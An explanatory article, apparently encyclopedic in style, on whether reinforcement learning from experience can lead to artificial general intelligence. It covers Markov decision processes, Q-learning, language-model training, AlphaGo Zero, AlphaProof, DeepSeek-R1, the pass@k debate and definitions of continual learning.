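# Learning from experience and optimal decision-making as a path to artificial general intelligence

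## The claim and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can learn from data that people have produced, such as books and web pages, or from its own experience, which consists of the observations, actions and rewards that arise as it interacts with its surroundings. The large language models behind today's chatbots were first trained on human text. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn from experience, by trial and error, to act in ways that earn more reward over time. The field grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the engineering theory of optimal control, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

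Some reinforcement learning researchers hold that AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by acting in the world, learning continually from what happens, and planning with what it has learned. AGI here means, roughly, a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. They argue that imitating human text will not be enough, because the text holds only what people already know. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known recent statement of this view. The view has several parts, and someone could accept that experience supplies knowledge that text lacks without accepting that it leads to general intelligence.

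### Agent, environment and reward

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's main textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), gives the standard formal version of the problem. An agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside the agent that responds to them. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number, along with a new observation. A step need not last a fixed amount of time. An action can be as small as a voltage on a robot's motor or as large as a decision to go to graduate school.

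Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so the boundary between agent and environment is not the physical boundary of an animal's or robot's body. A robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, and so is the calculation of its reward, even if all of these are inside the same machine. The agent may know exactly how its reward is calculated, but it cannot change the calculation, because the reward defines the task.

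In the simplest case, the agent observes the full state of the environment, Sₜ, which includes everything about the past that affects the future. The function p(s′, r | s, a) then fully describes the environment's behaviour by giving the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. Researchers call such a problem a Markov decision process. Real agents usually observe only part of the state and have to infer the rest from memory.

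This formalism rests on a strong assumption, which Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be captured as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. The designer must then decide what to reward. A chess program should receive a reward only for winning. If the designer also rewarded it for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

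### Policy, return and value

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. To compare policies one needs a measure of success that reaches beyond the next reward, and this is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less, and the sum stays finite even if the agent never stops. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight later rewards get.

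The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward, given that the agent follows a particular policy. Reward and value can come apart. A state may pay nothing itself and still have a high value because good states usually follow it. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state, and each Markov decision process with finitely many states, actions and rewards has at least one. Its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the approach in the 1950s:

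v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v∗(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′ and rewards r. Under optimal behaviour, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, given the action that makes this total largest. Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. An agent that knew the solution would need to look only one step ahead, because the values already account for later rewards.

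Solving the equations exactly requires accurate knowledge of p, full knowledge of the state, and enough computing power. In practice, at least one of these is nearly always missing. Backgammon meets the first two conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that an exact solution would take thousands of years. Learning agents therefore approximate the solution, and they can put most of their effort into the states they encounter.

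### A robot with three states

For example, a robot might collect empty cans for a reward of 1 each. Its world has three states: the hall, the kitchen and the end of the round. In the hall, it can pick up the 2 cans lying there, which ends the round, or walk to the kitchen for no immediate reward. The kitchen always has 10 cans, and picking them up also ends the round. The robot starts without any of this information.

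It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state, beginning at zero. After every step it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken part of the way towards what it has now seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

This is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The term r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is a sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using an experienced transition in place of the unknown probabilities. The step size α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot usually takes the action with the higher estimate but occasionally tries the other. Its estimates after each round are as follows.

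| Round | Action in the hall | Hall: pick up | Hall: walk on | Kitchen: pick up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up (a tie, broken at random) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | walk on (a trial) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | pick up | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | walk on (a trial) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 5 | walk on (now preferred) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

In round 2, the walk's estimate stays at zero because the kitchen's estimate is still zero when the robot arrives. The 10 cans then raise the kitchen's estimate to 5. The walk's estimate first rises in round 4, when its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and it moves halfway there, to 2.25. The robot's choice changes because 2.25 is more than 1.5.

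The Bellman equation gives a true value of 10 for the kitchen and 9 for the hall, which is the larger of 2 and 0.9 × 10. The robot's estimates approach these values if it keeps trying both actions. If it had always chosen the action with the higher estimate after round 1, it would have kept collecting 2 cans forever. In RL, a policy is optimal only for a given reward and discount rate. With γ below 0.2, for example, ten cans one step later are worth less than two cans now, so stopping in the hall is optimal.

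### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, developers split a huge body of human writing into tokens (words or pieces of words), give the network the beginning of a passage, and have it assign a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token the author wrote more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ. The model's predictions don't affect how the passage continues.

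Fine-tuning applies the same method to a much smaller collection of requests paired with good answers, many written by human experts. The model learns from these examples to respond like an assistant.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. In one version, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. In another, a program checks the result, for instance by running the model's code against tests. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. In terms of the loop, the weights determine a policy, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action.

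Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, contrast RL agents, which gather their own data, with language models, which they say learn by imitating patterns in human data. That description of language models fits pretraining and fine-tuning well, but it fits the third stage of training less well because the model then learns from the results of its own output.

The difference is clearer once the model is in use, because developers normally keep its weights fixed from then on. A user can still change the model's behaviour through in-context adaptation, which means putting instructions, corrections or documents into its input. The effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the input. Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations, but the weights stay the same. The robot in the hall, by contrast, changed its stored estimates at every step,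 and its design has no point at which learning stops and use begins.

### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define than the other parts of the claim. OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with the release of its Astra model in September 2026. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written afterward, Musser (2026) found researchers who disagreed about what the term requires.

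Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI requires breadth. On this view, the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things for which they had no direct training. A pocket calculator is superhuman but too narrow to count. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system must learn efficiently. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Under a third, common definition, a system must perform as well as people across the range of cognitive tasks, however it acquired its abilities. Musser adds that many people now use "AGI" for a system that surpasses people, which used to be called artificial superintelligence.

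The choice of definition affects the claim about experience. If breadth is enough, imitation of human text has already produced AGI, and the claim describes a path to something that already exists. If Bach is right, a model that has to read most of the internet doesn't qualify however well it performs, and better learning becomes part of the definition. Whether a system must learn from experience to reach AGI is an open, empirical question only if AGI is defined by performance.

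### From the child machine to 2025

Turing (1950) proposed that engineers build a simple "child machine" and educate it instead of trying to program an adult mind. This was partly for a practical reason: at Turing's own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write the adult version by hand. The child machine would become more likely to repeat events that led up to a reward signal and less likely to repeat those that led up to a punishment signal. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but the teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

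Turing also saw that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than their total number allows. A child who had to learn a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore thought the machine would need a second, "unemotional" channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. The current disagreement over how much a system should learn from human text and how much from reward is thus about as old as the field.

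Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers (draughts) program in 1952 and by 1955 had a version that learned from play. It scored positions by a weighted sum of features and played against another version of itself. After each exchange of moves, it shifted the score of the earlier position towards the score produced by a search from the later one. This is close to the robot's update, but Samuel included no reward for winning. Without one, scores can be perfectly consistent with one another and still have nothing to do with the game, as they would if every position had the same score. To guard against this, Samuel gave a large, fixed weight to having more pieces. Even so, the program sometimes got worse with practice, and he had to reset its largest weight to zero.

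Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing games and receiving the result at the end of each one. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares it with Neurogammon, his earlier network, which had learned from recorded expert games and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon began with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games against itself, a network given only the raw board as input was about as strong as Neurogammon.

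Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the network's input. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1, with more training and a short look-ahead search, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Robertie thought some of its novel strategies were better than the way top players usually played. The result is good evidence that self-play can match and surpass imitation, though the strongest versions still used human knowledge of the game. Backgammon also has exact rules, a simulator that needs little computation and an undisputed winner, and few tasks outside games have all three.

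RL systems went on to master Atari video games, Go and other simulated tasks. According to Silver and Sutton, these systems did not progress to open-ended real-world problems, and attention moved to language models, which could handle a far wider range of tasks. By 2025, RL had returned as a way to train language models to reason and write code.

Researchers now pursue three competing approaches to turning experience into general intelligence. The first starts from random weights and uses no human data, as the raw-board version of TD-Gammon did. The second is continual learning from a single stream of experience, with no separate training phase and no resets. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, traces this idea to his own 1994 design for an agent whose whole life is one trial. The third, which is closest to current commercial practice, starts with a language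 model pretrained on human text and adds to its knowledge through trial and error.

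## Experience and human data as sources of knowledge

A company that wants a program to invent cake recipes could train it in several ways. It could give the program cookbooks, which record what other people did (human examples), or pay a chef to read and score each new recipe (human ratings). It could have a second program write thousands of recipes to train on (synthetic data), or have engineers code the physics of baking so that the program can bake virtual cakes (a hand-built simulator). It could also bake the cakes and ask the people who ate them what they thought.

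Only the last of these gives the program experience of the real world. For Silver and Sutton, whose examples include the cake, experience means that the agent chooses the action and the environment determines what follows. A cookbook meets neither condition, because someone else did the cooking. The chef scores the agent's own choice, but has to guess because nobody has baked the cake. A simulator meets both conditions, so an agent can gain experience in it, but what the agent learns is only as accurate as the rules people wrote. Synthetic data is usually more like the cookbook, because the learner has no influence on it.

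An agent's experience can include people. When people eat food that an agent helped make and judge it, their verdict is both human feedback and a consequence of the agent's action. Silver and Sutton compare this to how a dog learns entirely from experience, even though much of that experience is of humans.

### Four features and a ceiling

Silver and Sutton expect agents in the "era of experience" to have long streams of experience, whereas earlier chatbots had short conversations and carried little from one to the next. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet for months, and could take a step that has no immediate benefit in order to gain one later. They also expect agents to act and observe through more than text, for example by running code, pointing a telescope or moving a robotic arm in a laboratory.

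Agents' rewards will be grounded, meaning they will come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the tensile strength of a new material. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine such signals to suit the user's goal and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction, though any measure can go wrong. Agents will also plan in terms of experience, by predicting what their own actions will do, whereas current models learn to reason from human reasoning. An agent that had copied human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits. People moved past such explanations by testing them against the world.

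The essay makes a weaker and a stronger claim about the limits of learning from humans. The weaker claim is that imitating people is probably not enough to produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies are not in the data and developers have nearly used up the best of it. The stronger claim also covers reinforcement learning from human ratings. Raters cannot reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see, so agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Neither claim rules out a system that starts with human data and then learns from measured results, and most of the evidence concerns such systems.

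A model trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network only to imitate chess games by players rated below 1,000. When it always chose its most probable move, it played at about 1,500, which is still far below master strength. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that follows the majority avoids many of them.

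### Go with and without human games

Go was a good test of the claim because nobody had managed to write down what makes a position good. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that programs had to learn this from databases of games or from self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo did both. One network learned to predict expert moves and then improved by playing against itself, and a second learned to predict the winner. In March 2016, the AlphaGo Lee version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles.

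AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a single network that takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation it follows the move with the largest sum

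Q + b · P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move, P is the probability that the network first gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and b is a factor shared by all the moves at that point. The second term shrinks with each visit, so the search also looks at promising moves that it has neglected. The program then picks its move according to how often the search visited each one. Once the game is over, training reduces this loss:

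l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), π is the share of visits each move received, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The network learns to predict the search's results without looking ahead, and a better network makes the next search stronger. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

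After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. This result is weaker evidence about the value of human data than it seems, because the programs also differed in other ways. In DeepMind's tests, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. Much of the rise from about 3,700 points to over 5,000 therefore probably came from the better network, although *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin, 2026), an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, credits it to the removal of human games.

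Two other comparisons are more informative. DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. This supports the weaker ceiling claim. AlphaGo Master used the new algorithm and network but also human data and hand-made features. It won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, so human data did not hold it to a human level. However, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after a longer training run of 40 days.

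In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then removed the Go-specific features from AlphaGo Zero. They trained separate copies of the resulting program, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go, giving each copy only the rules of its game. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the 12 most common human chess openings on its own.

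AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games during that time. As in backgammon, exact rules let it simulate any move (its successor, MuZero, learned its own model instead), and every game ended with a clear result. Self-play also gave it an opponent of its own strength, so it could learn something even from random play.

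### Proofs and reasoning

In mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether an attempt succeeded, as the rules do in chess. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checker.

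*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to train on. One problem could yield many statements because the translations varied. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of the problem and kept training on them before returning to the original.

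At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. Nature Asia (2025) reported that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge it has difficulty with other kinds of hard problems.

The thousandfold growth from human proofs to the machine proofs AlphaProof found through experience shows how far experience can extend a small set of examples. AlphaProof still relied on human data, however. People wrote most of the problems it worked on, including the million that were translated, and the model that translated them had learned from human text.

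The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar idea with ordinary language. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it reports a model called R1-Zero, which started as a pretrained language model and received no worked examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program gave each a reward for a correct result in the right format. The training signal for answer i was its reward compared with the rest of the group:

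Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

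R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. Its answers became longer, and it began to recheck its own work without having seen examples of this in the RL stage. It also mixed languages within an answer, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned the finished R1 model on thousands of readable worked solutions.

Turing's point about rewards applies to R1-Zero. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, so the model could not have learned English, Chinese or most of its mathematics from rewards alone. It learned those in pretraining, and RL changed how it used them.

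In all of these systems, people also wrote the learning rule. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a rule found by a machine, called DiscoRL. Many agents played Atari games, and a second network received each agent's predictions and rewards and set the training targets for that agent's network. The researchers then adjusted the second network so that the agents learning from it would earn more reward. Some of the agents' predictions had no meaning fixed in advance, so the search could produce quantities other than the usual value.

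The learning rule found on 57 Atari games outperformed rules that people had designed for those games. It also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. This is good evidence that experience can supply part of the learning method as well as the knowledge. People still chose the games, the networks and the outer procedure that improved the rule.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

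R1-Zero's results led to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve problems it could not solve before, or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

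pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Before reinforcement learning (RL), a model might solve each of ten test problems on 5% of its attempts. After RL, it might solve seven of them on 90% of its attempts and never solve the other three. Its average success rate would then have risen from 5% to 63%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

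The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can now solve fewer of the ten problems, which only the bottom row shows.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing their performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RL. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but the original models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model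 could solve.

One objection is that lucky guesses inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so pure guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read a sample of solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning behind most of the successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems even at large k.

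Others suspected that the training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest, while on some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, success at large k hardly improved or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

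Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a more controlled test. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that pretraining could not have covered them. A model first learned the functions one at a time. After RL on combinations of two functions, it could also handle longer combinations that it had not practised. Training on correct solutions without RL did not have the same effect. Most people would call combining known skills in a new way a new ability.

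Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a "new" ability. A useful definition has to fix the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero and would eventually produce any solution if it could keep trying. With no limit on attempts, no training would ever count as adding an ability. That would exclude even the training of AlphaGo Zero, which clearly learned Go, although its random starting network gave some probability to every move it later played. With a fixed number of attempts, whether training adds an ability depends on the task, the length of training and how often the model succeeded at the start.

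### Theorems that nobody had proved

Open problems in mathematics more directly test whether human data limits what AI systems can know, since no human text contains their solutions. In 2026, AI systems proved several open conjectures, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It concerns low-degree polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values stay between fixed bounds. If the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. One consequence is that, on most inputs to a problem without special structure, a quantum computer has no large advantage over a classical one in how much of the input it must read.

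Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relays Physical Superintelligence's account of how its system proved the conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The developers then gave it related problems, and while working on these it improved the result twice. Lean also accepted the final version.

The proof contradicts the stronger ceiling claim if that claim covers every system that began with human text and this system was one of them. The account quoted by Clark gives the timing of the run and the result of the check, but not the training data or the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether imitation would have been enough. If the system used Lean's verdicts to revise failed attempts, it was also learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's broad sense, which includes adaptation within a model's input as well as changes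 to its weights.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for a system trained on text, because a new theorem follows from axioms that people have already written down. Enough reasoning can reach the theorem without new observations, whereas the side effects of a new drug cannot be deduced from existing text. Success on open conjectures is therefore strong evidence that AI can go beyond human knowledge in mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can do so where the missing knowledge is about the physical world.

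### Synthetic data and simulated worlds

In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to have programs write more training text if human text runs out. Javed, Sutton's former student and the co-founder of their company Oak Lab, argues that people remain the bottleneck because someone has to decide which synthetic data is good. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. A company would first need experts who understood the problem to generate the right training data, unless the drone could learn from its own flights.

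Sutton objects that the data will be wrong. A program that generates a world is tiny compared with the real world, and it will leave out things that matter, such as the wear in a particular robot's motors or what another person is thinking. He is applying what the two call the big world hypothesis, the view that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) offers a partial answer to Javed. Two networks start from random weights. The generator writes short programs that output sequences of bytes, and the learner tries to predict each sequence. The generator is rewarded for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict, so the sequences get harder as the learner improves, and nobody has to select them. The learner's predictions of natural data improved predictably with more computing power, even though neither network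 had trained on any natural data.

This is an early proof of concept, but it shows that useful synthetic data doesn't always need a human judge. It also meets Silver and Sutton's condition that the source of data must improve along with the agent. It answers Sutton's own objection less well, because general patterns in sequences may help a model learn about motors faster but contain no facts about the wear in any particular motor.

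Self-driving cars are a harder case for Sutton and Javed. Their interviewer pointed out that newer companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with further training for real roads, and that this had been very effective. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators, find where they differed from the road and fix them, and asked why the agent should not do this itself. Javed accepts simulators that an agent learns from its own experience, because the agent can correct them when they are wrong.

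A simulator can also prepare an agent for reality without being exact, as long as its designers vary the right things. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation while varying the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties over ever wider ranges. No single setting matched reality. The network had to infer the current conditions from the first moments of each attempt, and this ability carried over to a physical hand. The hand solved the cube in 60% of trials when it needed 15 turns of a face, but in only 20% for the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

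### Starting without human data

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver founded after leaving DeepMind, plans to use no human data. In Google Cloud (2026), the company describes a "superlearner" that will rediscover language, science and mathematics from its own experience and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the first investment in the company, say the method uses no pretraining or imitation, and that an agent learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

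The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the DiscoRL paper, will run the company's reinforcement learning. The UK government is also funding the company, according to its *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026). The company still had no product in June 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, so the case for its plan rests on earlier systems.

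AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent for learning without human data. Its advantage over AlphaGo Master suggests that human data can leave a program with habits that further training does not fully remove. But learning from scratch is hard to start if random attempts almost never earn a reward. Go avoids this problem because one side wins even when both play at random. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, and every reward would be zero until it did. Pretraining makes sensible answers common enough for RL to reinforce. A system without pretraining needs a sequence of tasks that starts very easy and becomes harder in small steps.

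Designing that sequence puts human knowledge into the system. If engineers build the world in which the superlearner learns, Javed's question about self-driving simulators also applies to Ineffable: who will notice and fix what is missing from it? An agent that reinvented language in such a world would have no reason to arrive at English, so it would have to learn to communicate with people afterwards.

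Silver and Sutton wrote their essay together, but their companies have taken different approaches. Silver's Ineffable plans to deploy one of the largest clusters of a new type of Google Cloud machine. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Javed does not object to pretraining as long as the system keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends".

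Most large laboratories still pretrain first and then apply reinforcement learning. Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, think that language models can still improve a great deal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (2026). The evidence so far favours pretraining first for open-ended tasks, because no system that started without human data has yet matched the range of tasks a pretrained model can do. In games with exact rules, however, systems that started without human data have outperformed those that used it.

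## What counts as learning from experience, and how it is tested

Javed wants systems that keep learning while people use them. Researchers call this continual learning, but they disagree about what counts as an example. A chatbot that rereads its notes from last week acts differently because of past experience, even though its weights have not changed.

### Agents that never stop learning

Most work in reinforcement learning (RL) treats learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a good policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines the problems in which this search should never end. Informally, an RL problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning.

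The exact version starts from a set of base behaviours, Λ_B. Each base behaviour is a fixed rule that assigns a probability to every action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent, however it works inside, amounts to a search over such behaviours. At each moment it acts as one of them, and its learning rule determines when it switches. An agent "reaches" the set if it eventually adopts one base behaviour permanently, which is what *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), a later paper that builds on the definition, describes as the point where the agent stops learning. If Λ* is the set of agents that perform best, the problem is continual when

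λ* never reaches Λ_B, for every λ* in Λ*

The can-collecting robot's world did not change, so the best robot learns to walk to the kitchen and never needs to change again. Suppose instead that people move the ten cans between the hall and the kitchen every few weeks without warning. If the only base behaviours are "always stay in the hall" and "always walk to the kitchen", the best robot has to keep switching between them, which makes the problem continual.

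But the base behaviours could also include the rule "go wherever the cans were last time". A robot that adopted this rule on its first day and kept it forever would move around the building just as the switching robot does, yet by the definition it would have stopped learning. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that RL systems in use should learn continually, acknowledges that the definition depends on the chosen set of policies and the learning rule. One can therefore say whether a system is a continual learner only after specifying which behaviours count as fixed.

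*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines learning by what changes inside the system:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e is the new experience. U is the update procedure, which may change θ, s or both. In a language model agent, the stored state belongs to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, carries out its actions and keeps its records. The updates count as continual learning if they are meant to improve later work while preserving useful abilities. This rule doesn't require learning to go on forever, and it explicitly allows the weights to stay fixed.

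### Where an agent can keep its experience

The main options for storing what a system learns differ in how much they hold, the resources they use, how long they last and how easily someone can undo a mistake. *Continual Learning Exam* groups everything outside the weights together, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats the context (the text currently in the model's input) and external notes separately because they behave so differently.

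| Place | Capacity | Cost | Persistence | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Limited by the model's input window | Almost nothing to add, but the model processes it all again as it works | Until the session ends or the text drops out | Delete the text |
| External notes | Can grow without a larger model | Cheap to add, but searching and tidying get harder as notes pile up | Across sessions | Edit or delete one note |
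| Small added modules | Limited by the size of the module | Needs training, then no searching | Until someone removes or retrains the module | Detach the module; single facts are hard to remove |
| All the weights | Large, but shared with everything else the model knows | Most expensive to change, then no searching | Until later training overwrites it | Restore an earlier copy and lose what came after |

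The context works well over short stretches because it contains an exact record of what happened. But the model's performance can drop sharply well before the window is full, and summarising old text to make room permanently loses details. External notes avoid this limit, but a useful note doesn't help if the search ranks it too low to retrieve.

Added modules are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. They limit the damage that new training can do to old abilities, but the system then has to choose the right module for each task. After training changes either the original or the added weights, the model can use the lesson without searching for it, and may apply it to cases that no note would have covered. But the lesson is spread across many weights, so nobody can easily find it, tell when it was learned, or delete it.

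### A frozen model with a notebook

Suppose a frozen language model answers questions about a company's accounts. On Monday it takes ten queries to work out that the financial year starts in April, and it writes this in a notebook. On Tuesday it reads the note and answers a similar question in two queries.

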